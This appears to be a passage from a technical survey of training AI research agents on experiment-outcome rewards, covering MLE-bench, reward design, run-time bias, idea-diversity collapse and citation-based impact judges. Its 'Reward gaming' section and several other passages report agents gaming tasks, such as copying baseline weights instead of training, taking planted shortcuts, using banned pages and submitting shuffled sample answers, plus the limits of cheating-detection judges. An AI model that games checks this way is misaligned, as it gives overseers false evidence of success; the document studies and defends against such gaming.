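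Scores near the ceiling provide little training signal. The medal rate for o1-preview doubled to 34.1% when a medal on any of eight attempts counted, so attempts at the same task often had different outcomes. If each attempt has a 50% chance of a medal, all attempts in a group of eight receive the same reward less than 1% of the time. At 95%, this happens in about 66% of groups, and those groups provide no training signal.

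Continuous scores avoid exact ties, but when all the attempts are near the ceiling, the differences between their scores are mostly noise. Suppose the attempts' true quality has a standard deviation of two points, and random seeds add noise with a standard deviation of one point. Noise then makes up 20% of the variance in scores. If the attempts are all excellent and the standard deviation of their true quality is only 0.3 points, noise makes up 92%, yet GRPO's updates don't get smaller to account for this.

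Percentiles can make this worse. *MLE-bench* lists three competitions in which the top score barely differs from the median, so a tiny lucky gain could move an agent past half the competitors. A developer can retire such tasks or lengthen the time budget on hard ones, but each replacement task needs its own test data and checks for leaks.

### Memorised solutions and leaked answers

Kaggle's winners often post their methods online, and these posts may be in a model's pretraining data. Chan and colleagues tested whether this affected GPT-4o's results. They estimated the model's familiarity with each competition from the probability it assigned to the text of the competition's pages, and found no relation between familiarity and performance. They also rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to disguise their origin. The medal rate was 8.4% with the disguised versions and 8.5% with the originals.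 This is good evidence about GPT-4o, but the researchers make no guarantees about later models.

Recall does harm when the model recalls a winning method in some of a group's attempts and tries something new in others. The recalled method will usually score higher, so the update trains the model to rely on memory. If the model recalls the same solution in every attempt, there is little harm, because all the scores rise together.

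Other tasks leak the answers through their files. The *MLE-bench* maintainers know of four competitions in which the data available to agents reveal the test labels or make a near-perfect score trivial. A model trained on all the available columns may pick up the leak even if the agent doesn't intend to cheat. Agents can also look up answers. Starace and colleagues gave their agents internet access but banned pages such as the papers' original code repositories. Using a program to search the logs, followed by human review, they found that 10 of 646 attempts had used banned pages, and they set those scores to zero.

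### Lucky seeds and overused validation sets

Brilliantov and colleagues observe that published MLE-bench results rarely use more than three seeds, and that the margins between systems can be smaller than the spread between runs. On the leaderboard, for example, one of the 61.3% entries has a standard error of 1.3 points, and the next-best entry without known leakage scored 59.6% with a standard error of 0.9. The gap between them is only about 1.1 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. More seeds would help, but one pass through the 75 competitions can take 1,800 GPU-hours.

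Agents also have to choose among their own attempts, usually by testing them on a validation set, which is data held back from training. Suppose an agent builds 100 models that all have a true accuracy of 80%, and tests each on 1,000 examples. Each measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.26 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest measured accuracy will be about 83.2%.

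The risk grows when each result influences what the agent tries next. If an agent picks one of $N$ possible models using $n$ validation examples, a standard bound says that with probability $1-\delta$ the true error rate exceeds the measured one by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 100 models chosen in advance, 1,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 6.2 points. But an agent that reacts to a "better" or "worse" after each of 100 tests could follow $2^{100}$ different paths, which raises the bound to 19 points. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) addresses why the actual gap might stay much smaller than this in ordinary machine-learning research. Its title suggests an explanation based on compression. If a few tokens are enough to describe how to build the final model, there are far fewer possible models than paths.

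Choosing the final submission by its validation score noticeably lowers results in practice. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments in which choosing by test score instead raised medal rates by 9 to 13 points. When Brilliantov and colleagues had an agent make many independent attempts and submit the one with the best validation score, that submission was 6.8 percentile points below the agent's best attempt. In a single long session the loss was only 1.9 points, perhaps because the agent kept using the same validation procedure.

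The reward should therefore also measure how well the agent chooses its final submission. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent by its best test result over all iterations. This is a reasonable measure of what an agent can find, but used for training, it would reward luck and never penalize a bad final choice. A trainer can instead make the agent nominate one submission and score only that. OpenAI's revised MLE-bench lets agents see the test score of up to three submissions, which leaves a little room for lucky selection but much less than unlimited access would.

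A drop from validation to test scores doesn't prove overfitting, since the hidden cases may be harder. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, accounts for this by measuring how much a fixed reference design's score drops on the same cases. In a task about multistorey concrete buildings, the agents' scores fell by 0.107 more than those of the best-known designs, and about half of that excess was related to building size, which counts for more in the hidden set. The paper also examines seven tasks in which development scores were an especially bad guide to hidden test scores. In five of them, the main failure was that the agent had not tested its work on cases like the hidden ones. Scoring agents on a hidden test set gives them a reason to learn to do such testing.

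### Reward gaming

In the RE-Bench task about speeding up a fine-tuning script, an agent can satisfy both the timer and the comparison of weights by copying the baseline model's weights and skipping the training. According to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, an independent replication attempt, METR reported in June 2025 that models gamed this task in almost 100% of attempts. This task is the most exploitable in RE-Bench, so its rate is weak evidence about the rest of the benchmark.

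Later figures vary widely with the tasks. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that METR found gaming in 18 of 789 GPT-5 attempts (2.3%) on RE-Bench and a second set of tasks called HCAST. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its judges classified the final solution as gaming in 57.1% of their decisions. The rate was 82.5% when the same entities appeared in both the training and test data, but 16.3% when the data contained no real signal to learn. Models sometimes take a shortcut when one is available, so a trainer should expect similar behavior wherever a task has an unnoticed flaw.

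Prompts that stress valid methods are a weak safeguard against gaming. In *BAITBENCH*, such a prompt reduced gaming by about 6 points on average, but one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, gamed 8 points more often with it.

Removing the opportunity to cheat works better. Zou and colleagues prevent the agent from editing the evaluation code, and a separate program can compute the validation score so that the agent doesn't report its own. Some loopholes need a specific rule. *MLS-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to invent better machine-learning methods, found that agents could raise their scores just by making the model larger, so it added a limit on model size.

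Developers often use a second model to catch the remaining cheating. In PostTrainBench Lite, a language model looks for violations such as training on the test data, and any attempt it classifies as cheating gets a reward of 0. But honest attempts can greatly outnumber dishonest ones, so even a low false positive rate can penalize many of them. METR's judge for GPT-5 missed 16.7% of gaming and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest attempts. If those rates applied to 789 attempts of which 18 involved gaming, the judge would catch 15 of the 18 and also flag about 35 honest attempts. Most of the attempts given a reward of 0 for cheating would then be honest, while the three undetected attempts might receive the highest scores in their groups. A person could review the 50 flagged attempts, but manual review becomes impractical in a training run with hundreds of thousands of attempts.

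### Whether the problem was worth solving

Even a score that nobody could game would not measure how well the problem was chosen. Chan and colleagues point out that their competitions come with a clear problem statement, clean data and a metric, whereas real AI research often involves working out the dataset and the metric. The weights in a PaperBench rubric reflect a judgement of how important each part of a paper is relative to its other parts, so an agent that fully reproduced a paper would score 100% whether the paper was trivial or important.

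Prizes for the 75 Kaggle competitions totaled about $1.9 million, which gives a rough idea of what a solution was worth to someone. The medal rate doesn't account for prize money, so a medal for helping to decipher ancient scrolls counts the same as a medal in a practice competition.

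## What happens when an agent is trained on experiment results

Two groups of researchers have trained models using scores from real experiment runs as rewards. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang trained a small model to solve Kaggle competitions, and Si and colleagues trained a larger model to propose better ways of training language models. Average scores rose in both studies, but training also favored programs for reasons that had little to do with their quality, such as finishing quickly or rarely crashing.

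### A small model on twelve competitions

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 MLE-bench competitions. They chose competitions in which the untrained model could write at least one valid solution in 128 attempts, so that training had something to reinforce. Each run used proximal policy optimization and took one to three days on eight GPUs.

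In each rollout, the model wrote a short plan and a program. The program ran, and the competition's grader scored its predictions. For half of the prompts, the model had to write a solution from scratch, and for the other half it had to improve an earlier program that it was shown along with the program's output. Including these improvement prompts led to better final scores in 10 of the 12 competitions, with an average improvement of 8% across all 12.

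### Why fast programs receive more updates

Machine-learning programs may take anywhere from a second to hours to run. If the trainer waits for the slowest program before each update, most of the hardware sits idle. Distributed training systems therefore run programs on many workers at once and update the model as results arrive. When Yang and colleagues trained a model this way on a text-classification competition, the average run time of its programs fell sharply. The model settled on logistic regression, which ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although slower programs scored higher.

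They explain the drift as follows. Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that the model proposes program $x$, $\Delta t_x$ the program's run time and $\hat A_x$ its average advantage. In a training period of length $T$, the number of finished runs of $x$ is roughly

$$n_x \approx \frac{\pi(x)\,T}{\Delta t_x}$$

Every finished run contributes one update, so the total push towards $x$ is

$$G_x = \frac{\pi(x)\,T}{\Delta t_x}\,\hat A_x\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)$$

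The run time in the denominator means that a program ten times as fast gets ten times as many updates. Multiplying each update by $\Delta t_x$ cancels it:

$$G'_x = \pi(x)\,T\,\hat A_x\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)$$

Suppose the model proposes logistic regression and gradient boosting (a method that combines many small decision trees) equally often. Logistic regression takes 1 minute and has an advantage of 0.2, while gradient boosting takes 10 minutes and has an advantage of 1. In 100 minutes, the formula gives 50 finished runs of logistic regression and 5 of gradient boosting. The total push toward logistic regression is 50 × 0.2 = 10, and the total push toward gradient boosting is 5 × 1 = 5, so training favors the worse method. Weighting each update by its run time in minutes changes these totals to 10 and 50, the same one-to-five ratio as the advantages. In practice, the researchers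 divide each run time by the batch average to keep the updates from growing too large.

The derivation assumes that each kind of program takes up a share of the workers' time equal to its probability. If every worker instead finishes one program before drawing the next, a slow program delays all later draws equally, so fast and slow programs finish in the proportion in which the model proposes them. Fast programs then have an advantage only when a time limit stops the slow ones or the trainer updates on early results without waiting for late ones. Otherwise, weighting by run time would overcorrect.

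The experiment only partly supports the correction. With the weighting, the model found gradient boosting and scored higher, but the average run time still fell during training. The decline could be due to time limits or to simple programs having fewer ways to fail.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontis-MA1*, train a 35-billion-parameter model on similar tasks but arrange the training differently. Their trainer waits for all 16 programs in a group but not for other groups. Slow and fast programs written for the same prompt therefore count equally, and the average training step still fell from 97.0 to 50.8 minutes. Quick tasks could have supplied more groups than slow ones, but in two runs the researchers checked, every task's count stayed within two steps of the median.

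### Partial credit for programs that crash

A 3-billion-parameter model often writes programs that crash. If every crash earns the same reward, a program that fails while saving its predictions looks no better than one that cannot load the data. Yang and colleagues therefore gave partial credit:

- A program that fails completely gets −10.
- A failing program gains 0.1 for each progress marker in its output. The markers cover importing libraries, loading data, building the model, training it and running it on the test data.
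- A valid submission gets its competition score, usually between −1 and 1, with the sign reversed if lower is better.

A program that crashes after loading the data thus gets −9.8, and one that reaches all five markers but produces no valid submission gets −9.5. The markers rank failures but keep them far below an ordinary success. One flaw is that a valid submission can score below a failed program. In one competition, the untrained model had a log loss of 11.48 when an agent framework prompted it. Under these rules, that submission would earn −11.48, less than a program that never started.

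A frozen copy of the original model inserts the markers, which are print statements, before the program runs. If the model in training wrote its own markers, it could earn credit by printing "loaded data" without loading anything. The frozen copy receives no reward, so it has no incentive to do this. The trained model could still print the right phrases in its own code, but it would have to match the wording that the scoring script looks for. Even then, it would gain at most 0.5 points, compared with roughly nine for a valid submission.

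With partial credit, average scores rose faster and fewer training runs failed to produce any valid solution. Rewarding only the final score also led the model to a poor strategy in a competition about finding the phrase in a tweet that conveys its sentiment. The model stopped using the training data and instead coded the competition's similarity measure and searched the test text for the best-matching phrase.

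### How the trained model compared with larger ones

After training, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 programs from the small model for each competition and reported the best score. They compared this with scores from much larger models that an agent framework had prompted for 24 or 100 hours. They report that the small model did best in 8 of the 12 competitions, but in their table of scores it beats every prompted model in only 7. On average it did 22% better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The difference ranged from a 72% lower error at classifying leaves to a 35% lower score at matching patent phrases.

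The comparison gives the trained model an advantage. Its reward was its score on the same competition test data used in the final evaluation. The best of its 128 programs was also selected using the test labels, whereas the prompted agents had to choose a submission without seeing test scores.

The gain over the untrained model is more convincing. On the leaf competition, for example, log loss fell from 0.884 with prompting to 0.124 after training. A small model can therefore improve greatly on a problem it practices for days. But each copy was trained and tested on only one competition, so this isn't evidence that the model got better at machine-learning engineering in general.

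### Running ideas automatically

Si and colleagues separated the idea from the code. One model, the ideator, describes a change in words, and an automatic executor turns the description into a score. The executor has three parts:

- The implementer gives the idea and the original code to a language model, which writes ten versions of the code changes in parallel. If a version doesn't fit the original files, the model has two chances to repair it. The first version that fits goes forward, though it may still crash when it runs.
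- The scheduler checks what hardware the experiment needs and submits the job when that hardware is free.
- The worker runs the experiment on GPUs and uploads the logs, which contain the score.

The post-training task was the mathematics task from the opening example. In the pre-training task, the ideator had to speed up the training of a 124-million-parameter language model on web text. The score was 1 divided by the prediction error (the loss) after 25 minutes of training.

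The researchers first used the executor for evolutionary search, which leaves the ideator's parameters unchanged. The ideator proposed 50 or 80 ideas in each round. After the first round, some prompts contained earlier ideas that had beaten the original code, with instructions to propose variants that combined their strengths. Others contained a random sample of earlier ideas, with instructions to propose something completely different. The split was even at first, and the share of prompts for variants grew over time.

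| | Original code | Evolutionary search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pre-training time to target loss | 35.9 min | 19.7 min | 2.1 min |

The human result in the first row came from a student in a Stanford class that assigned the same problem. The human result in the second row was the record in a public speed competition as of December 2025. On pre-training, the search nearly halved the original time, but its result still took about nine times as long as the record.

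Search also did better than sampling the same number of independent ideas, so the models were using earlier results. But only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas in later rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found its best post-training idea in the second round, and GPT-5 also levelled off early.

### The average rises but the best result does not

The researchers then used the same executor to train the open-weight model Qwen3-30B as an ideator with GRPO. The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds on the post-training task, and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds on the pre-training task. The highest reward in each round fluctuated without a clear upward trend on either task.

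Failed runs received 0, so the average reward depends on both how many ideas run and how good they are. The original post-training code scores 0.480. If 53% of the ideas ran and matched that score, the average would be about 0.253, and if 71% did, it would be about 0.343. On the pre-training task, a rise from 63% to 80% would likewise raise the average. Fewer failed runs could therefore account for the entire gain on both tasks.

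Meanwhile, the proposals became less varied. At the start of pre-training, 51 of 128 proposals used one of two simple changes, either replacing one standard method of rescaling the network's internal signals with another or averaging recent versions of the model's parameters. By the end, 119 of 128 did, and the ideator wrote much less reasoning before each proposal.

Reinforcement learning took a lot of compute to get these gains. At 427 GPU-hours per round, 68 rounds of pre-training experiments could use about 29,000 GPU-hours, while a search with 800 ideas could use about 2,700. These results don't show that search is a better algorithm than reinforcement learning, because the searches used stronger models.

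### Why safe ideas crowd out better ones

The rule that failed runs score 0 helps explain the narrowing. A safe idea that nearly always runs but only matches the original code can earn a higher average reward than a risky idea that improves the result when it runs but often crashes.

| | Safe idea | Risky idea |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it runs | 95% | 40% |
| Score when it runs | 0.48 | 0.60 |
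| Average reward | 0.456 | 0.240 |
| Expected best of 4 attempts | 0.480 | 0.522 |
| Expected best of 10 attempts | 0.480 | 0.596 |

In a large group split evenly between the two ideas, the mean reward is 0.348 and the standard deviation is about 0.246. A successful run of the risky idea gets an advantage of +1.03, almost twice the +0.54 for a successful run of the safe one. But each crash gets −1.42, and the risky idea crashes 60% of the time. Its average advantage is therefore −0.44, compared with +0.44 for the safe idea. GRPO trains the ideator to stop proposing the risky idea, even though it is the only one that beats the original code.

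Training also favors ideas that the model already proposes often. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which an outcome's total training signal grows with the probability that the model already assigns to it. The two simple changes had this advantage because they made up 40% of the proposals before training.

In the example, the risky idea would have the higher average reward if it ran more than 76% of the time. Whether an idea runs depends partly on which model writes the code. On the post-training task, 84% of Sonnet 4.5's ideas ran when Sonnet wrote the code, but only 42% of the same ideas ran when GPT-5 wrote it. An execution reward therefore reflects both the idea and the model that codes it. In the early rounds of reinforcement learning, proposals with the longest reasoning ran less often than those with the shortest. Si and colleagues suspect that longer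 reasoning led to more complicated ideas, which would explain why the ideator learned to reason less.

One response is to improve the executor so that it can implement more complex ideas. The original researchers proposed this direction, and *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) uses the case to test whether models can pick it. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to change the learning objective instead, because it took the high overall execution rate as a sign that execution was already solved.

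A model's ideas can narrow even when nothing crashes, so a better executor may not be enough to keep them varied. In *REI*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose software improvements, rewarding each idea according to a learned judge's prediction of its benefit. During training, measures of variety in wording changed by only 2–8%, while those for the underlying methods changed by 18–29%. More accurate judges made the narrowing worse. As accuracy at ranking pairs of ideas rose from 55% to 83%, the most common family of methods grew from 49.1% to 62.5% of proposals. This suggests that even a perfectly reliable reward would not keep a model's ideas varied.

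### When the best result matters more than the average

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* that a model trained for discovery can have a very low average reward as long as it beats the existing record once. A research team can discard 127 failed proposals and keep the one that works, which other people can then reuse. A model that serves customers needs to give good answers on average, because a customer who asks a question usually gets only one answer.

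This argument holds only if the team can tell a good result from a lucky one, usually by running the winner again, and has the resources for failed attempts. In the table above, the risky idea has the higher expected best result only with four or more attempts, so a team that can run only two should choose the safe idea.

Si and colleagues tried three ways to restore variety, all on the post-training task, and stopped each early when it showed no clear gain:

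- They added randomly chosen ideas and results from the previous round to the prompt. This brought no significant improvement.
- They rewarded longer outputs, with a cap of 0.3. The reasoning stopped shrinking, but the total reward didn't rise.
- They penalized proposals that shared many words with those of the previous round. Similarity stayed steady and the reward rose, but not markedly faster than before.

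The results of *REI* suggest why the third attempt did little. A penalty on shared words can be avoided by describing the same method differently. Zou and colleagues instead sort ideas into families of methods and correct the reward by family:

$$\tilde r_i = r_i - \lambda\, s\, \varphi(c_i)$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of rewards in the group, $\varphi(c_i)$ measures how far the average reward of idea $i$'s family lies above or below that of other families, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The correction exempts the best idea in each family, so a strong idea isn't penalized for belonging to a popular family. In a commercial recommendation system, adding the correction raised the success rate of a single idea from 68% to 69%, and the chance that at least one of three succeeded from 79% to 83%. These gains are modest, but variety should help more when there are several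 attempts, which is consistent with the larger gain for three ideas.

### Rewarding the best of a group

Another approach is to change what training maximizes. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) sets out the usual objective and the alternative, which for a single prompt are

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(y)\right] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max\{r(y_1),\dots,r(y_k)\}\right]$$

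The first objective rewards the average quality of an attempt $y$, and the second rewards the quality of the best of $k$ attempts. In the earlier example, the safe idea scores higher under the first objective, and the risky idea scores higher under the second once $k$ is at least 4. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that learning the second objective is in general $k$ times as demanding as ordinary reinforcement learning.

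Yuksekgonul and colleagues use a compromise called an entropic objective. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) writes it in a form that makes the compromise clear:

$$J_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta r}\right]$$

This is close to the average reward when $\beta$ is near 0 and approaches the maximum as $\beta$ grows. At $\beta = 1$, the safe idea scores 0.461 and the risky one 0.284. At $\beta = 10$, the risky idea scores higher, at 0.509 compared with 0.475 for the safe one.

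The method sets $\beta$ separately for each group so that the weights on the attempts are as uneven, by a standard measure, as they would be if half the attempts shared all the weight equally. The next table applies the version of this rule used for Frontis-MA1 to the four measured proposals from the first section.

| Proposal | Measured accuracy | GRPO advantage | Entropic advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
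| A | 0.60 | +0.96 | +8.28 |
| B | 0.50 | +0.53 | −0.32 |
| C | 0.42 | +0.18 | −0.81 |
| D (crashed) | 0 | −1.66 | −1.00 |

Training now reinforces only the best proposal and penalizes a crash little more than a mediocre result, which encourages the agent to propose riskier ideas. It also discourages B, even though B beat the original algorithm's 0.48. This rule is therefore a poor choice for training an agent to make modest improvements reliably.

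Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the objective by training a 120-billion-parameter open-weight model on one problem at a time, at a cost of about $500 per problem. One problem was to write a fast GPU program for a given calculation. In their full method, the model starts its attempts from earlier solutions, favoring those that are good and those it has seldom revisited. The table shows the fastest program from each variant of the method. The best human program took 1,371 microseconds.

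| Training objective | Builds on earlier solutions | Fastest program (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic, adaptive β | Yes | 1,203 |
| Entropic, fixed β | Yes | 1,484 |
| Average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| No training | Yes | 2,061 |
| Entropic, adaptive β | No | 5,274 |
| Average reward | No | 5,329 |
| No training | No | 5,352 |

The objective made a large difference only when the model could build on earlier solutions. Without them, even the entropic objective barely improved on no training. The results cover only one problem, and the researchers acknowledge that more tuning might help the weaker variants. Still, the results suggest that changing the objective alone might not have been enough to fix the ideator in the second study, which always started from the original code.

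### Training across many tasks

Training on one problem produces a solution to that problem, but *Frontis-MA1* aims to produce a better agent by applying the entropic rule to a large collection of tasks. The researchers built 5,758 executable machine-learning tasks and first fine-tuned their model on 26,259 examples of successful programs and useful revisions. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model to draft, improve and debug programs, and to combine two programs. A second model screened programs for reward gaming before they ran, because early models had learned to submit shuffled copies of the sample answers.

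On 22 MLE-bench competitions, with 12 hours on one GPU for each attempt, training raised the number of medals in 66 attempts from 26 (39.39%) to 40 (60.61%). A more elaborate search with the same model reached a medal rate of 71.21%. Each medal depends on the program the agent selects after a long search, and reinforcement learning failed to improve this kind of result in the second study. But the comparison before and after training combines fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much the entropic rule contributed. On ten scientific problems outside the training tasks, the trained model matched the best published result on seven, while the original model did so on five.

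Standard GRPO can also work better when it trains on more than one problem. Lu, Konan and Liu (2026), in *Scientist World*, converted 1,000 research papers into tasks in which an agent tries to improve on the paper's own method. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to propose ideas, which a fixed, much stronger model carried out. The median score on tasks kept out of training rose from 41 to 84 after fine-tuning and to 106 after GRPO, about the level of frontier models. The stronger model probably helped, since it could implement ideas for which a weaker one would have written code that crashed. However, a higher median does not show that the trained model's best ideas improved.

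All of these systems learn from the measured outcome of a finished run. *Frontis-MA1* reports that this signal doesn't fully capture whether a research direction is promising or worth more computation. It also reports that its system is better at optimizing solutions than at judging which ideas to pursue.

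## Building a reward that predicts scientific impact

An execution reward doesn't measure the choice of problem. To reward that choice, a trainer can train an impact predictor on what happened to past papers and use its output as the reward. Tong and colleagues did this with a predictor called Scientific Judge, which they used to train an idea generator called Scientific Thinker. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) describes a predictor and a generator that both start from a stated research goal. Both teams chose citations as their measure of impact. They then had to correct for each paper's field and age, train the predictor, turn its output into a reward, and train the generator.

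### Choosing a trace of impact

Citations are the obvious measure of impact because they exist for millions of papers and are easy to collect, but they have well-known faults. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, point out that citations arrive late and depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' networks. They trained their predictor on journal decisions instead.

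Experts sorted the journals of eight social sciences into four tiers. The team reduced each article to a short pitch that gave the research question and the theory but no methods, results, authors or journal name. They fine-tuned language models to predict the tier from the pitch. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best fine-tuned model scored 55.0% in public administration, the hardest field, and 85.5% in psychology, the easiest. GPT-5.5 without fine-tuning averaged 30.9%.

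In management, the team also asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members to sort pitches. Their majority vote was right for 41.6% of the 89 pitches on which the vote had a clear winner, while the best fine-tuned model was right for 59.2% of all 120. Editors normally read the whole paper, but these experts had to guess a past decision without the methods and results, so the comparison doesn't show that the model would make a better editor.

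A journal decision is a noisy label for an idea, and much of the noise comes from things an idea generator cannot change, such as the quality of the execution and the authors' connections. *Merit or networks?* (Li, 2026) compared five influences on where 5,848 economics working papers ended up. Of the variation in placement that the five together explained, execution quality accounted for 37.3%, the authors' connections for 24.2% and idea quality for 16.4%. The idea's share may be an underestimate, because Li measured idea quality with a predictor that is right only about 70% of the time. Among papers with ideas rated only "fair", 1.9% of those by unconnected authors reached one of the top five journals, compared with 14.1% of those by highly connected authors.

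A trainer can also collect ratings from the people who will use the ideas. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two PhD researchers and three language models each rate the same 2,000 ideas, and trained a separate predictor for each rater. On pairs ranked by one of the PhD researchers, the predictor trained on that person's ratings picked the higher-ranked idea 80.0% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the predictor trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings. The two predictors received slightly different inputs, which may explain some of the gap, but Haiku's ratings were still a poor substitute for this person's. Ratings can be collected quickly, but they record one person's preferences, and that person may misjudge what other researchers will find useful.

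### Correcting for field and age

A paper from 2012 has had longer to collect citations than one from 2024, and a paper on language models has more potential readers than one on formal logic. A predictor trained on raw citation counts would therefore learn to give higher scores to old papers in large fields.

Tong and colleagues dealt with this by comparing papers only in matched pairs. Both papers in a pair belong to the same narrow subject category and appeared at about the same time. If $c_{\text{hi}}$ and $c_{\text{lo}}$ are the higher and lower citation counts, the pair also has to satisfy

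$$c_{\text{hi}} - c_{\text{lo}} \ge 8 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{c_{\text{hi}} - c_{\text{lo}}}{c_{\text{hi}}} \ge 0.3$$

A pair of papers with 20 and 10 citations passes, but one with 200 and 150 fails because the gap is only 25% of the higher count. This procedure produced 720,341 training pairs from 2.1 million papers published through 2024. About 83% of the pairs are in physics and about 10% are in computer science.

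Kale and colleagues used only papers with a computer science label, including interdisciplinary ones, and divided each paper's citations by its age in years. A paper with 60 citations gets 5 a year if it is 12 years old and 20 a year if it is 3. This correction is rougher because it assumes that citations arrive at a steady rate, although a paper from late 2024 had barely begun to collect them when the team recorded the counts in March 2026. It also doesn't adjust for differences between subfields, so a predictor can gain accuracy just by recognizing a popular topic.

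Journal decisions also need a correction for age because standards change. Gong and colleagues trained a model for management research on articles from 2015 to 2020, and it was 46.7% accurate on recent articles, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer ones. The older training data led it to assign the top tier about 50% too often.

### Training a judge on pairs of papers

Scientific Judge reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which paper has more citations. Training uses GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Citation counts provide the correct answers that research ideas otherwise lack, but only for papers that already exist.

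Language models often favor whichever option comes first. Tong and colleagues therefore showed the model each test pair twice, swapping the order of the papers, and counted the pair as correct only if the model picked the more-cited paper both times. Random guessing would score 25% on this test, and a model that always picked the first paper would score 0%.

This is why some untrained models score far below 50%. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 5.3%. A model that ignored the papers' content and picked the first one 95% of the time would score 4.75% (0.95 × 0.05). Training raised the small model to 61.9%, but part of that gain probably comes from no longer favoring the first paper rather than from learning about citations.

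The most accurate judge has 30 billion parameters and reached 82.7% accuracy on the main test of 1,000 pairs. The table compares it with the same model before training. In the last two rows, the training pairs came only from computer science.

| Test | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Main test, papers through 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Review scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
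| Attention in news and social media | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Biology papers | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Mathematics, trained on computer science | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Physics, trained on computer science | 64.4% | 70.9% |

The result for 2025 papers is useful because the judge's training data included nothing that recent. But the team counted those papers' citations in July 2026, about 7 to 19 months after publication, so the test measures early attention rather than lasting influence. The high score on conference reviews is partly due to easy pairs, since the team kept only papers near the top or bottom of each year's ratings. The typical gap within a pair was 6.1 points on a 10-point scale. The gain in biology is small and comes from only 160 pairs.

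The main test is also easier than the training data, because the papers in each test pair must differ by at least 32 citations and by at least half of the higher count. Two ideas from the same generator are likely to be much closer in value than these pairs, so the judge will probably make more mistakes when it supplies a reward than it does on the test.

To test whether the judge merely recognizes famous authors or fashionable topics, Tong and colleagues built 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist, and 245 pairs on closely related topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points on these pairs, so fame and topic explain some of the gain, but not all of it. When the judge compared Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models with a paper about a tool for extracting information from text, it counted the Gemini brand in the report's favor in its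 written reasoning. The judge predicted the citations correctly, but for a reason that had little to do with the quality of the idea.

With no special training, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test, close enough to the trained judge's score that the difference could be chance. On computer science pairs it scored higher than the trained judge, at 87.5% against 83.5%. However, it may have memorized citation counts for some older papers, and Tong and colleagues report no result for it on the 2025 papers. A smaller judge is still much cheaper to use during training, which can require more than a hundred thousand comparisons. All these results come from the developers' own tests, so a trainer should also look for independent tests of impact judgements before relying on such a judge.

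### A tournament between ideas

Scientific Judge compares two ideas, but GRPO needs a number for each one. Tong and colleagues get it from a tournament. The generator proposes $G$ ideas in response to the same prompt, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} s(o_i, o_j)$$

Here $s(o_i, o_j)$ is 1 if idea $o_i$ beats idea $o_j$ and 0 if it loses. With four ideas, there are six comparisons. If the best idea wins all three of its comparisons, the next wins two, and so on, the rewards are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Their average is 0.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.373, which gives the advantages in the table. The expected citations are invented.

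| Expected citations, weak group | Expected citations, strong group | Wins | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 | 3 | 1 | +1.34 |
| 3 | 300 | 2 | 2/3 | +0.45 |
| 2 | 200 | 1 | 1/3 | −0.45 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | −1.34 |

Training encourages an idea from the weak group of four that might earn 4 citations as strongly as one from the strong group that might earn 400. It also discourages a strong-group idea that might earn 100 citations as strongly as a weak-group idea that might earn one. This may be acceptable, because the generator's ideas can still improve over many updates if it keeps moving toward the better ideas in each group, even though no reward measures their absolute quality.

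Rewarding ideas by comparing them with others in the same group makes progress hard to see. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the group's average reward is always 0.5. A plot of average reward during training will be flat whether the ideas are getting better or worse. To measure progress, the trainer has to compare new ideas with something outside the group, such as ideas the model produced before training.

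A tournament also ranks ideas that are equally good, so the winner among four versions of the same proposal would still get the full +1.34 advantage. The pairwise results can also be inconsistent. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D, the rewards are 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 0, and training can only push the generator away from D.

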